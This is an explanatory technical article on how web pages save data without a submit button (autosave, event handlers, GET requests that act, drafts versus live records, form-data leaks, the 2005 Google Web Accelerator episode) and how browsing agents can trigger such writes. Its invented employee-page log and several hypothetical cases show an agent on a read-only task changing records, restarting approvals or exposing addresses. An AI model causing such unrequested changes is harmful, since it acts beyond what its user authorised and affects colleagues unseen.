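# Hidden write requests in web interfaces and the side effects of browsing agents

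## Background: web requests, page events and browsing agents

A browsing agent is an AI model that operates a web browser, reading pages, clicking, typing and navigating to carry out a user's task. Suppose a manager asks an agent which departments an employee could be moved to, and the agent opens the employee's page and tries the entries in the "Department" dropdown. The page has no save button and saves each selection immediately. The agent reports the list of departments correctly, but its selections have also changed the employee's department to Logistics.

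The manager had set a read-only task, which asks for information and authorises no change to the site's data. The agent nevertheless caused a hidden write, in which an action that does not look like saving or submitting makes the browser send a request that changes data on the server. The transfer to Logistics is a side effect, a change that the task neither asked for nor needed. Since the answer was right, the agent and the manager have no particular reason to check for it. Whether an action that looks like reading changes something depends on what the browser sends to the server, what the page's code does between clicks, and how little of this an agent can see.

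### Requests, responses and sessions

Under HTTP, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol, a browser sends a request and a server returns a response. A request starts with a method, such as GET or POST, that names the kind of operation, followed by an address. Headers then give further details, and some requests also have a body that holds data, such as the contents of a form. The response contains a status code (200 for success, 404 for a missing page) and usually some content. Loading one page can take dozens of requests, which the browser normally doesn't show the user.

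What happens on the screen changes the server's data only if a request reaches the server. A write request causes the server to change stored data or act on the outside world, for instance by sending an email.

HTTP does not link a user's requests to one another, so a site needs a way to recognise a user who has signed in. Usually it relies on a cookie, a short piece of text that the server sends once and the browser returns with later requests. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025), a revised specification of the mechanism, gives the example of a session identifier called SID with the value 31d4d96e407aad42. The browser attaches that string to every request within the cookie's scope, and the server uses it to look up the session and identify the user.

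The identifier ties a request to a session but carries no information about what caused the request. Requests triggered by a deliberate click, a timer in the page's code or an agent's stray keystroke all arrive with the same cookie, and the server treats them all as the user's own. Security engineers know the problem from attacks in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user has an open session. Bingler and colleagues note that the server may then act as though the user had authorised the action. A browsing agent in a signed-in browser can produce the same result without an attacker. An ordinary session uses one cookie for both reading and writing, but the cookie specification also describes a site that issues a separate cookie for each and asks the user to sign in again before a change if the write cookie is missing.

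### What "safe" and "idempotent" mean

A request's method is the first clue to whether it writes. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), better known as RFC 9110, defines the methods in the table below, except for PATCH and the very recent QUERY, which have separate standards.

| Method | What the request asks for | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Send the current content at this address | Yes | Yes |
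| HEAD | The same, without the content itself | Yes | Yes |
| OPTIONS | Report how a client may communicate with this address | Yes | Yes |
| QUERY | Run the query in the body and return the result | Yes | Yes |
| PUT | Create or replace what is at this address | No | Yes |
| DELETE | Remove what is at this address | No | Yes |
| POST | Process the enclosed data by the site's own rules | No | No |
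| PATCH | Alter part of what is at this address | No | No |

A safe method has an essentially read-only meaning. In Fielding's wording, "the client does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. Safety describes only what the browser asks for, and the server may do more. For example, most servers log every request they receive, and a click on an advertisement sends a safe request that often charges the advertiser's account. Under the standard, the client did not ask for these effects and cannot be held accountable for them.

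If an address such as "page?do=delete" performs a deletion, the HTTP standard says the site owner must disable that action for safe methods such as GET. But nothing in the protocol enforces this rule, so a GET request can change data on a site that breaks it. When that happens, the owner is at fault under the standard, but the data remains changed.

A method is idempotent if sending the same request several times has the same intended effect as sending it once. Two PUT requests that set an employee's department to Logistics leave the employee in Logistics, while two POST requests that add a comment may leave two comments. The distinction exists so that software can recover from a broken connection. A browser that never received the response to a PUT can resend the request, but it should not automatically repeat a POST unless it can tell that the repetition is harmless or that the first attempt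 never took effect.

An idempotent request can still do harm, since DELETE is idempotent. Idempotence guarantees only that repeating a request has the same intended effect as making it once. The server may still log each repetition or add to a revision history each time, so an agent that repeats a PUT because the page seemed unresponsive can leave extra records even if the final value is the same. A single PUT can also affect resources at other addresses. In Fielding's example, an article's "current version" has its own address, and replacing it may create a new entry among the stored versions and new links between them.

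A request's method can also make a read look like a write. Many sites send searches by POST because long queries fit poorly in a URL. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) points out that an observer without specific knowledge of the site cannot readily tell such a search from a POST that changes something. Its solution is the QUERY method, which carries its input in the request body, as POST does, but is explicitly safe and idempotent. QUERY became a proposed standard only in June 2026, so agents will continue to encounter searches sent by POST.

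The idea of safe methods is much older than browsing agents. The HTTP/1.0 specification of 1996, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, states that "the software represents the user in their interactions over the Internet" and advises writers of client software to let users know about any action that might have unexpected significance for themselves or others. Fielding keeps a version of this advice, saying that a browser should distinguish safe from unsafe methods when it presents possible actions, so that the user can know about an unsafe one before it happens. The advice assumes that a person looks at the screen and decides what to do, but someone using a browsing agent has usually handed both tasks to the agent.

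### Requests that no page load announces

On the early web, a request generally had a visible result. The user followed a link or submitted a form, and a new page replaced the old one. Most sites now use JavaScript, code that runs inside the page and can send requests without replacing it.

A script can send requests in several ways. The fetch function sends a request with nearly any method and returns the response to the script, which may update part of the page or do nothing visible. A beacon is a small POST request that the browser sends in the background, even if the page closes; the script doesn't receive the response. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open and carries messages both ways, which suits chat and shared documents. Once it is open, its messages have no HTTP method, so the table above can't be used to judge them.

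A page can send such requests without anyone clicking. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* reports, citing Google's search relations team, that Google's crawlers send PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests as well as GETs, because JavaScript sends them while the crawler renders the page. HEAD, OPTIONS, PUT, PATCH and DELETE together make up less than 1.5% of crawler requests, and HEAD and OPTIONS are safe. But crawlers mostly see public pages, while an agent in a signed-in session sees the pages where people edit things, so more of these requests are likely there.

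### Page events

The browser fires an event when something happens on the page. Developers can attach JavaScript code, called a handler, to an event, and the browser runs the handler whenever that event fires. The event itself sends nothing to the server, but the handler can. Two dropdowns can therefore look identical even though changing one re-sorts a list and changing the other saves to a personnel database.

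Three of the relevant events concern form controls. The input event fires as the user edits a value, typically at every keystroke in a text field. It does not fire when a script assigns the value directly, according to the *Element* page on the event in MDN, Mozilla's reference work for web developers. An agent that fills in a field may still trigger the event, because automation libraries such as Playwright fire the usual events themselves so that pages behave as they would for a person.

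The change event fires when the user commits a value, and when that happens depends on the control. According to MDN's *HTMLElement* page on the event, it fires for a dropdown when the user selects an option, for a checkbox when the user ticks or unticks it, and for a text field only when the field loses focus after an edit. Moving through a dropdown with the arrow keys can also fire the event, even if the user never presses Enter. Firefox used to wait for Enter or a loss of focus, but since version 63 it has behaved like the other major browsers.

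The blur event fires when an element has lost focus, for example because the user has selected another one. Clicking into a field and out again triggers it, even if the user edits nothing.

The remaining events concern the page as a whole. The pagehide event fires when the browser leaves a page, and visibilitychange fires when the page goes out of view or comes back. Schöler's *Reliably sending a request when the user leaves the page* explains that a page becomes hidden when the user goes to a new page, switches tabs, closes the tab, minimises or closes the browser or, on a phone, switches to another app. *Don't lose user and app state, use Page Visibility* (2015) warns that a phone's operating system may kill a background app without notice, and advises saving the session at every change of visibility because no other event is dependable. MDN's *Document* page on visibilitychange shows a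 handler that sends a beacon with usage statistics as soon as the page becomes hidden. A similar handler could send a half-finished draft, and an agent might trigger it just by opening a second tab to compare two records.

### What the agent sees

A browsing agent repeatedly observes the page, chooses an action, and executes it in the browser. Each observation is a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a structured text description of the page's controls, which browsers build mainly for screen readers), or both. Neither shows any of the server's data beyond what the page displays.

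*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets agents explore several courses of action and back out of bad ones. It defines a web environment as a tuple E = (S, A, T, O), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T: S × A → S gives the state that follows an action, and O maps a state to what the agent can observe. The paper divides the state into a temporary part and a persistent part. The temporary part, or page state, includes the scroll position, open tabs and the current elements of the page. The persistent part, or stored state, includes the server's database, cookies and other data that the browser keeps.

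A state is a pair s = (t, p), where t is the page state and p is the stored state. An action that only reads changes only t. A hidden write changes p when the agent expects only t to change. In the employee's case, choosing Logistics changes t so that the box reads "Logistics", whether or not the page saves the choice. If the page gives no sign that it has saved, O returns the same observation for both outcomes, so the agent can't tell them apart by looking at the screen. Some pages show a small "Saved" message, which helps an agent that notices it, but only after the write has happened.

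Dihan and colleagues define safe actions as those that modify only temporary state, such as scrolling, interacting with dropdowns and toggling checkboxes. (This sense of "safe" differs from that of HTTP's safe methods.) The definition classifies actions by effect, but the examples classify them by type of control, and the two give different answers on the employee's page. Classifying a dropdown as safe is correct if it only filters search results but wrong if its handler saves the selection, and the accessibility tree may describe both dropdowns in the same words.

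Stored state is a broad category. A cookie that remembers a preferred language survives a reload, but it stays in one user's browser, where colleagues won't notice it. Opening a page adds a line to the server's access log, which also changes stored data, so a rule against all such changes would forbid opening any page. The most important changes are to the live record, the version of the data that other people and systems act on, as opposed to a private draft. For example, the department listed in an employee's live record can determine who approves their leave and which budget funds their salary.

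## How editing a field saves data without a submit button

The employee page saves the department as soon as the dropdown changes. Other pages wait until the user stops typing, leaves the field or closes the tab, and some save every half minute or so. These are all forms of autosave, in which the page saves changes without the user pressing a save button. The harm from an accidental edit depends on when the page sends the request and whether the request changes the live record or only a private draft.

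### What sets off a save

Text editors usually save while the user types. The input event fires at every keystroke, so a handler that sent a request each time would send nine for the word "Logistics". Developers avoid this by debouncing. Each keystroke restarts a countdown, often of about a second, and the page sends the request only when the countdown finishes. The request is usually a POST, PUT or PATCH containing the field's full current text. The user may see "Saving…" change to "Saved", or nothing at all. Google Docs, which has no save button, shows a similar message beside the document's title.

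Debouncing suits the way people type. Someone who mistypes a word and corrects it within the second triggers only one save, which contains the corrected word. An agent may take several seconds to choose its next action. If it types a test word and then deletes it, the countdown can run out in between, and the server then receives the text both with and without the test word. Playwright's *Forms* describes two ways to enter text, filling it in all at once or typing it key by key, and this can happen with either.

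A single action completes the value of a dropdown, checkbox or switch, so the page can save it without waiting for further input. On many settings pages, the change event fires and its handler immediately sends a request, often a PATCH that contains only that field. The new setting may already be in force by the time the user sees the switch move. Interface designers often reserve switches for settings that take effect at once and use checkboxes where a Save button follows, but nothing enforces that convention.

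Tables and contact cards often let the user click a piece of text, edit it in place and click elsewhere to finish. Leaving the field fires a blur event, and also a change event if the user edited the text. A handler for one of these events then sends the new value to the server, usually in a PATCH or POST request, and the field turns back into plain text. Saving code attached to the change event runs only after an edit, but code attached to blur also runs when the user clicks into the field and out again without editing. Unless that code compares the old text with the new, it sends the same text back to the server, which may record an update to an unchanged value.

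Saving on a timer separates the request from the user's action. Dynamics 365 Customer Engagement, Microsoft's system for customer records, works this way. In the version that companies run on their own servers, the form saves an existing record 30 seconds after a change, and each further change restarts the timer, according to Microsoft's *Disable auto-save for a form or organization*. The save leaves out the field that the user is currently editing. A timer in the page's code triggers the save, so no browser event fires at that moment. The user sees at most a small indicator of unsaved changes in the lower right corner, which an agent reading another part of the page could easily miss. In the cloud version, Microsoft also turns autosave on by default.

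Other clicks can also save a Dynamics form. Microsoft's *Form OnSave event (Client API reference) in model-driven apps* says that clicking the Refresh button fires the form's save event, even when no data has changed. Microsoft's *Understand AutoSave* explains that a custom button whose command is written in Power Fx, the company's formula language, saves the form by default before running its own logic. If the user is filling in a new record, the app tries to create it from whatever they have entered so far.

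A page with a visible Save button may still save edits automatically. Dynamics used to hide the button when autosave was on, but Microsoft's *Save is always visible in the command bar on edit forms* describes a later release that shows it whether autosave is on or off. An agent therefore can't assume from the button that its edits to such a form will stay unsaved until someone presses it.

The last opportunity to save comes when the page disappears. A handler for visibilitychange or pagehide can then send a beacon or a fetch request with the "keepalive" option. Both continue after the page is gone, so the user doesn't see them. In Dynamics, leaving a record or closing its window saves any pending changes, so an agent that closes the tab to abandon an edit saves it instead.

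Handlers for these events are common. *Every Keystroke You Make* (Munir, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports handlers for pagehide on 77% of about 15,000 websites from the top million, for blur on 75% and for visibilitychange on 51%. These figures don't show how many sites autosave, because 81% of all the handlers were installed by third-party scripts, which come from companies other than the site's owner, and many of those scripts measure visits or advertising. An agent that finds a blur handler on a field therefore learns very little about whether leaving the field saves it.

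### Private drafts and live records

How much harm a keystroke can do depends on where the site saves the data. Gmail saves a half-written message in the user's Drafts folder, and the recipient sees nothing until the user presses Send. But typing in a shared Google Doc immediately changes the text for everyone who has it open.

SAP, which makes software for running businesses, keeps drafts separate from live records in applications that use its Fiori design. When a user starts to edit a record, the application creates a draft, a full copy of the record. According to SAP's *Draft Handling*, it saves this copy every 20 seconds, and the live record changes only when the user clicks Save. A user who leaves with unsaved changes may get the option to keep the draft. In the text for that option, SAP promises that nobody else will see the changes and that other processes will not react to them. SAP's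 *Implementing the Behavior of Draft-Enabled Business Objects* explains that the application sends draft entries to the server even if they are incomplete or inconsistent, and runs the full checks only after the user chooses Save.

In this design, requests for a draft differ little from requests for a live record in network traffic. SAP's *Fiori Drafts*, a guide for developers, lists the following requests.

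| Request | Effect on the server |
|---|---|
| POST with the action "draftEdit" | Creates a draft from the live record |
| PATCH with IsActiveEntity=false | Updates the draft |
| DELETE with IsActiveEntity=false | Deletes the draft |
| POST with the action "draftActivate" | Copies the draft into the live record |
| PATCH with IsActiveEntity=true | Updates the live record directly |

Both PATCH requests name the same record and may contain the same new value. Their addresses differ by one word, and that word determines whether the change will ever affect anyone other than the user. An observer who sees only the method can tell only that something on the server is about to change.

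In SAP's design, a private draft also locks the record so that two people can't edit it at once. Suppose an agent presses Edit to read the options in a dropdown, then moves on to another page. A colleague who tries to change the record now gets an error message with the name of the agent's user. Under SAP's design guidelines, the lock expires after 30 minutes without activity; in the Java framework that the developer guide covers, the default is 15 minutes. After that, the colleague can take over, but first sees a warning that someone else has unsaved changes. The framework deletes an abandoned draft after 30 days by default.

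An agent can also mistake its own draft for the saved version. Under SAP's guidelines, lists show the draft's values to the user who is editing and the last saved version to everyone else. If an agent changes a delivery date as an experiment and later reads the date from a list, it may report its own unsaved value as the official one.

The publishing system WordPress uses both designs, depending on the post, as the code of its *class WP_REST_Autosaves_Controller {}* shows. If the post is already published, WordPress saves the autosave as a separate revision, keeping one per user, and readers continue to see the published text. If the post is still a draft, the user is its author and nobody else holds the editing lock, the autosave overwrites the draft and, according to a comment in the code, creates no revision. An agent that deletes a paragraph from its user's unfinished article may therefore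 destroy the only stored copy of that paragraph, even though no reader sees a difference.

A smaller problem with published posts is that an autosaved edit can stay on the server after an agent undoes it. Suppose an agent adds a sentence, an autosave stores it in the separate revision, and the agent then removes the sentence. The next autosave compares the text with the published post, finds no difference and returns the existing revision, which still contains the sentence.

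Autosave can also determine whether colleagues see a draft. *Changeset 62311* (dmsnell, 2026) changed how the development version of WordPress autosaves posts that several people edit at the same time. WordPress keeps a newly opened post as an "auto-draft" and leaves it out of the list of posts, so people who closed such a post could not find it again. With the change, the first autosave turns the auto-draft into an ordinary, listed draft. This prevents lost work, but it also means that a few test words in a new post are enough to leave an entry in the list. The published reference code of the class doesn't contain this rule.

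Dynamics has no such buffer for existing records. Each autosave goes to the live record, and Microsoft warns that plug-ins, workflows and scripts set to run on saving will run every time. If the company audits changes, each save also creates a separate update entry. Microsoft advises against using these entries to measure how often employees work on a record, because their number depends on how each person uses the form.

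A mistaken edit does more harm on a live record than in a draft, because the owner has time to notice the mistake and discard the draft. A payroll program may read the wrong value from a live record before anyone looks at it, and correcting the value doesn't undo what the program did with it.

### The employee page, request by request

The following log and its effects are invented. An employee in Sales has a pending pay rise with two of the three required signatures. Her manager asks the agent which departments the employee could move to. The agent opens the employee's page, selects Finance to see whether more options appear, and then selects Sales again to leave everything as it was.

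```
10:14:02  GET    /employees/4127                               200
10:14:09  PATCH  /employees/4127   {"department": "Finance"}   200
10:14:16  PATCH  /employees/4127   {"department": "Sales"}     200
```

The GET loads the page. Each selection fires a change event, whose handler sends a PATCH, and the server accepts both PATCH requests. Whenever an employee's department changes, the site's rules add an entry to the audit log, email the payroll team (at most once an hour for each employee), and restart any approval in progress, since a different department may have different approvers.

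| | Before | After the first PATCH | After the second PATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | Sales | Finance | Sales |
| Audit entries | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Emails to payroll | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Signatures on the pay rise | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The department is the only row of the table that the agent can see, and its value is the same as at the start. Screenshots from 10:14:03 and 10:14:17 would be identical. But payroll has an email about a move to Finance, and the hourly limit prevents a second email from correcting it. The two approvers have to sign again and may ask the manager why. The audit log names the manager for both changes because the agent worked in the manager's session.

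All of this can happen on a site that works correctly. The server responds to each request as it arrives, with no information about whether a later one will reverse it. Microsoft advises developers to make their extensions respond to specific changes rather than run at every save. That helps with saves that touch unrelated fields, but it wouldn't help here because the department did change twice.

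The same two selections would have had different effects on a page built differently. A page that saves 30 seconds after the last change would have sent a single request with the value Sales, or none if it first compared that value with the stored one. In an SAP-style draft, both PATCH requests would have gone to the private copy. Payroll would have received no email and the signatures would have stood, although the record would have been locked to colleagues for a while. On a page with an ordinary Save button, the selections would have stayed in the browser. An agent therefore can't reliably infer from one of these pages that trying out a dropdown is harmless on the others.

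### Early display, Escape, Cancel and the back button

Many pages show a change before the server has confirmed it, which developers call an optimistic update. When the user flips a switch, the script moves it at once and sends the request in the background, so the page feels quick even on a slow connection. If the server accepts the change, nothing more needs to happen on the screen. If the server rejects it, the script should move the switch back and show an error, but a poorly written script may leave the switch in its new position.

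The screen doesn't reliably show whether a change has been saved. A dropdown may read "Finance" while the server still holds "Sales", because the request is on its way or has failed. Some scripts keep failed requests and send them again once the connection returns, so an edit that seemed to fail can reach the server minutes later. If an agent reloads the page to check, the reload can itself send the edit, because it fires the pagehide event, which some pages use to save changes when the user leaves.

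Users learn to undo mistakes with Escape, Cancel or the back button, and these work as long as the edit exists only in the browser. Escape closes an open dropdown, and in many in-place editors it restores the earlier text, but it cannot recall a request that the browser has already sent. If an agent types into a field that saves after a one-second countdown, waits for the save, and then presses Escape, the old text may reappear on the screen while the server keeps the new text.

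The Cancel button has a similar limit. It discards changes only if the dialog holds them to send together at the end. If every switch saves immediately, Cancel just closes the window. The two kinds of dialog can look the same, so a user may wrongly expect Cancel to undo changes that have already been saved.

The back button is the riskiest of the three, because leaving the page triggers a save. In Dynamics, an agent that changes a field, realises the mistake and presses Back within 30 seconds saves the change. The browser can also show a copy of the earlier page from memory, with the old value still on it. In SAP's design, leaving the page saves the latest state of the draft without changing the live record. The Discard button deletes the draft, which is what many people expect Cancel to do.

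Once the server has stored an edit, restoring the old value takes another write, as on the employee page.

### The case for saving automatically

Developers adopted autosave because people lose work. The 2022 version of SAP's *Draft Handling* says drafts let a user resume after an interruption, prevent loss if the application stops unexpectedly, and keep two people from editing the same record at once. Autosave also helps when phones close background apps or connections are unreliable. A user who writes for an hour and loses the connection while submitting may lose all of that work, but with a save every 20 seconds would lose only a sentence or two.

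Autosave can also help people collaborate, because when a Dynamics form saves, it fetches and shows changes that others have made to the record. Microsoft expects most people to appreciate not having to save manually, but lets companies turn autosave off if their own extensions rely on users saving deliberately. If autosave is off for a form, users who try to leave with unsaved changes get a prompt to save them first.

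Automatic saving protects long text fields much more than dropdowns. Long text takes effort to write and is easy to lose. A dropdown takes a second to set again, so saving it immediately protects almost nothing, yet dropdowns often control the fields that trigger notifications and approvals. The risk of losing work is therefore a strong reason to store drafts, but a poor reason to write every selection straight to a live record. Sites save selections immediately mainly for convenience, because the user makes one click instead of two. This is reasonable for the user it was designed for, who means every click, but it works badly for an agent that uses controls to find out what they contain.

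Drafts also have drawbacks. Users must remember to publish them, and locks and forgotten copies accumulate. SAP's guidelines include several different warnings for users who encounter a colleague's draft. Still, if an agent makes stray edits, a forgotten draft does much less harm than a restarted approval.

### Text captured before submission

Forms that don't edit an existing record, such as those for signing up, searching or asking for a quotation, also send typed text before anyone submits it. They often do so for good reasons, such as checking whether a username is free or suggesting searches. Munir and colleagues found that the search box Google provides for other people's websites sends its text to Google as soon as someone types in it, to offer suggestions. Requests like these mostly just read data, but others store the text, sometimes on the servers of a company that the user has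 never heard of.

The best-known measurement dates from 2021. Senol, Acar and colleagues (2022), in *Leaky Forms*, sent an automated browser to the 100,000 most popular websites, once from Frankfurt and once from New York. On each site the crawler looked for an email field, following up to ten links if the first page had none. A trained classifier recognised the fields, and found 76% more of them than a search for fields that the page itself marks as email fields would have done. The crawler typed an address that was unique to the site, with irregular pauses between keys as a person would make, and pressed Tab, which fired the blur event. It never submitted a form. The researchers then searched the outgoing traffic for the address, including encoded and hashed versions. (A hash is a string computed from the address; two companies that compute the same hash know that they have the same person.)

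When visited from Frankfurt, 1,844 sites sent the address to a tracking, marketing or analytics company before submission, and 2,950 did when visited from New York, 60% more. These counts exclude requests to the site's own servers and to companies the researchers didn't classify as trackers, because such requests may have an ordinary purpose like checking a username. Including them raises the counts to 4,395 and 5,518. The paper gives two totals for the sites where the crawler filled in an email field from Frankfurt, about 52,000 and about 60,000. Depending on which is right, 3.1% to 3.5% of those sites leaked the address to a tracker, and the equivalent range for New York is 4.8% to 5.6%.

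Some recipients collected the text keystroke by keystroke. FullStory, a service that records visits so that a site's owner can replay them, received addresses this way on 182 sites in the Frankfurt crawl. Deleting the text from such a field doesn't help, because the company has already received it. Senol and colleagues also found 52 sites on which recording services collected passwords. They judged this accidental, and Yandex, whose service accounted for 50 of the 52, released a fix after they reported it.

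Within six weeks, 88 sites had sent 290 emails to addresses that the desktop crawler had typed but never submitted. Most of the emails offered a discount or invited the recipient to return. If an agent types a client's real address into a form to see the next step and then gives up, the client may receive a similar email as a side effect of a read-only task.

Senol and colleagues wrote to 58 of the sites and received 30 replies. Several site owners, including those of the project-planning site Trello, said they had been unaware of the collection and had removed it. Declining cookies made little difference. Among sites with a consent dialog that the crawler could operate, refusing everything reduced the number of leaking sites from 202 to 201 in visits from Frankfurt and from 228 to 199 in visits from New York. These figures are out of date, since by February 2022 the researchers could no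 longer reproduce several of the leaks on the most popular sites.

In the 2021 crawl from Frankfurt, Facebook's tracking script sent hashed addresses from 17 sites as part of an event called "SubscribedButtonClick", although the crawler had not clicked any submit button. Fortune (2022) reported that, after the study came out, the researchers found that both Meta's and TikTok's scripts collected data when a visitor clicked most buttons or links that led away from the page. An agent that clicks a link to leave a half-filled form without submitting it could therefore trigger the collection.

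In *Tracker Installations Are Not Created Equal*, Kieserman, Andreou and colleagues (2025) examined how site owners had configured these scripts on 40,150 websites. Google's script was on 73% of the sites and Meta's on 28%. But owners had set up Meta's script to collect form data on 62% of the sites that used it, compared with 12% for Google's. About one in six of all the sites studied therefore had a Meta script configured to collect form data. The researchers attribute the difference in form collection partly to installation, where Meta presents it as a standard step and Google doesn't. They also confirmed that Meta's script may respond to clicks on buttons and links unrelated to the form. Their percentages describe settings, not actual transmissions.

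Munir and colleagues measured transmissions using a crawler in California that visited about 125,000 pages and filled in forms without submitting them. Third-party scripts had keystroke handlers on 38.5% of the sites, and on at least 3.2% they also sent the captured text to a third-party server. That is close to the share of sites in *Leaky Forms*, but comparing them doesn't establish a trend because the newer study counted only text captured through keystroke events, included recipients that were not known trackers, and drew its sites from the top million.

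Keystroke handlers were the smaller part of the problem. Munir and colleagues found that 14.5% of the sites had scripts that collected form entries without such handlers, most commonly by reading the contents of the fields directly. These scripts don't depend on how the text got into the field, so an agent whose tool fills in a whole address at once, without keystrokes, can still expose the address.

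## Writes caused by opening a page or following a link

On some sites, an agent can change data just by opening a URL, because the server makes the change before returning the page or the page runs a script that makes it. The request for the page is usually a GET, which the HTTP standard defines as safe, so an agent that follows links only to read has little warning that a link will change data.

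### Links that act when something fetches them

Clicking a link normally sends a GET request to its address. WordPress' developer note *Speculative Loading in 6.8* (2025) uses the term "action URL" for an address that changes the site's data when someone merely visits it. WordPress considers this bad design, since such changes should normally go through POST. Chrome for Developers' *Guide to implementing speculation rules for more complex sites* (2025) describes such links, including /logout, as "not uncommon", but gives no count.

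| Link | What the server may do on a GET | What the user may find later |
|---|---|---|
| Log out | End the session | A sign-in page in every tab |
| Delete | Remove the record | A missing record |
| Confirm or approve | Accept the request | An approval that nobody gave |
| Unsubscribe | Take the address off the list | No more newsletters |
| Add to cart | Add the product | An extra item at checkout |
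| Single-use sign-in link | Use up the link's token | A message that the link is invalid |

The token in a sign-in link is a long random string that the server accepts only once. MDN's *Speculation Rules API* gives other examples of addresses that have side effects when opened, including ones that switch the site's language and ones that make the server text a sign-in code to the user's phone.

### Records of viewing

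Some sites write on a GET because their users want them to. For example, opening a message in a web mailbox marks it as read. Bicking (2005), in *Google at it again*, argued that opening a message should use GET like any other link, but should also mark the message as read. He had seen no reasonable way to reconcile this with the HTTP standard.

Many people use unread messages as a list of what they still have to deal with. If an agent opens twelve new messages to summarise them, they no longer show as unread, and one that the summary mentions only briefly may go unanswered.

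Some records of viewing are visible to other people. Many chat services show the sender when the recipient has opened a message. Email senders can get similar information by embedding an image and watching for the request that loads it. *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017) mentions this as a simple way to test whether an address is valid. LinkedIn can tell members who has looked at their profile, depending on the viewer's privacy settings. If a recruiter asks an agent to compare 60 candidates without contacting any of them, and the agent opens all 60 profiles, some of the candidates may learn that the recruiter is interested.

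Opening a page can also use up a limited allowance. Some news sites let each visitor read a few articles a month for free, so an agent that opens five articles to find one figure may leave the user with no free articles for the rest of the month.

### Pages that write as they load

A "New" button often creates a record before the user types anything, so that autosave has somewhere to put the text. WordPress does this with its auto-drafts. An agent that opens "New invoice" to see which fields the form requires may leave an empty invoice. If the system numbers invoices when it creates them, the agent may also leave a gap in the sequence.

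Opening a record for editing can lock it, as in SAP's applications. A developer commenting on *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on Signal v. Noise, the blog of the software company 37signals, described building systems in which a GET request for a record, sent with the intent to change it, locked out other users.

The server sometimes creates the draft or the lock when it receives the request for the page, and sometimes a script in the page does so by sending a second request. A program that downloads the page without running its scripts causes only the first kind of write. A browsing agent can cause both because it works in a full browser.

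### The Google Web Accelerator

On 4 May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program meant to speed up browsing. Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported that the program kept copies of pages on the user's computer and on Google's servers, and prefetched pages, meaning it loaded them before the user asked for them. Unlike a search engine's crawler, it worked inside the user's session and could follow links that appear only after signing in.

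37signals made Basecamp, a tool for managing projects, and Backpack, a tool for organizing personal information that had launched that same week. On 5 May it investigated reports that users' Backpack pages were disappearing. According to Signal v. Noise, the accelerator had been fetching the addresses behind links such as "delete this". Each fetch was a GET request with the user's cookies, and the server carried out the deletion. Hicks reported that Basecamp and Backpack users also complained of deleted accounts.

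A confirmation message didn't prevent the write, because the script that displayed "Are you sure?" ran when someone clicked the link, and the accelerator requested the address without running the script. An agent that copies a link's address and opens it directly also skips the confirmation.

A commenter on Signal v. Noise also said the accelerator had deleted important sales leads from a company database. Mike Rumble, a web programmer, told Hicks that Apple's .Mac mail signed him out at every click, apparently because the accelerator had fetched the sign-out link. But several commenters tried and failed to reproduce the deletions on their own sites, and they disagreed about which links the accelerator fetched. One saw it fetch a link only after the pointer had rested on it for about half a second. The evidence from 37signals is stronger because the company traced the losses in its own applications.

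Marissa Mayer, Google's director of consumer web products, first told Hicks that most reports she had seen of damaged applications appeared unsubstantiated. When she heard about 37signals, she said some sites might not comply with a web standard that the accelerator relied on. The accelerator skipped addresses containing a question mark, on the assumption that links for actions such as deletion would normally have one. But an address such as /pages/42/delete has no question mark, and the HTTP standard doesn't require one. Mayer said Google would redesign the prefetching if the assumption turned out to be wrong.

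Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, conceded that deletion should technically use a button instead of a link, but added that many sites depart from the standards and that Google had to take this into account. His colleague David Heinemeier Hansson argued in the comments on Signal v. Noise that the standard's wording, that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything but retrieve, allows exceptions for good reasons. Many developers thought a login page was a good enough reason, because it kept automated programs out.

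In *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, Willison (2005) began with the same argument and abandoned it within a day. Even without the accelerator, a malicious page could make a signed-in user's browser request the delete link. Willison then learned that switching to POST doesn't stop such attacks by itself. In *Google Web Accelerator == Pitiless Enforcer of Web Design Patterns*, Lefkowitz took Google's side and expected that developers would have to review ten years of web applications. In *Breaking the Web We Have*, Bicking replied to such arguments that software has to cope with the web as it is, and noted that Mozilla's browser prefetched only where a site had opted in.

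Developers had a practical reason for using the unsafe links. Bicking complained that HTML, the language of web pages, offered no link that sends a POST request. A developer needed a form or a script instead, and one form couldn't contain another, so a page with a delete option beside every item was awkward to build.

Under the standard, the developers were at fault, and Fried accepted this. But the people who lost their pages had written neither program, and Google could have predicted the problem by looking at ordinary websites. Hansson's defence also depended on the assumption that only people act behind a login page, which is no longer true when users give browsing agents access to their accounts.

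37signals blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause. The accelerator's requests carried the header "X-Moz: prefetch", so the server could refuse any request with that header by returning status code 403 ("forbidden"). Google stopped offering downloads within days, according to MediaPost's *Google Puts Brakes on Accelerator* (2005), but cited a lack of capacity.

When the accelerator returned in October 2005, the header no longer identified it, so the block stopped working. Andrews warned other WordPress developers about this in *Google Web Accelerator*. Bicking at first thought the new version was worse than the old one, but then noted that it seemed to skip addresses with a question mark. Google discontinued the program in 2008. In *An HTTP lesson from Google*, Tauber (2005) hoped the episode would teach a new generation of developers the dangers of using GET in place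 of POST. Chrome's remark about log-out links, twenty years later, suggests that developers only partly learned that lesson.

### Mail scanners and one-click unsubscribing

Mail security software can cause the same kind of damage because it may open the links in an email before the recipient does, to catch harmful ones. Microsoft's Safe Links service scans addresses before delivery and "detonates" those without a valid reputation, opening them in an isolated environment to see what they do.

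Kwitny (2023), in *Possible major problem with MS Defender scanning/clicking links*, described an organisation that emailed its staff links for approving or rejecting requests. In July 2023, the system started approving requests as soon as the emails arrived. "Approve" was the first link in each email, and when Kwitny put "Reject" first, the system rejected every request instead. Kwitny logged IP addresses and traced the visits to Defender, the Microsoft product that includes Safe Links. Kwitny's workaround exempted these emails from phishing checks, so an attacker who forged the sender's address could also get past the checks.

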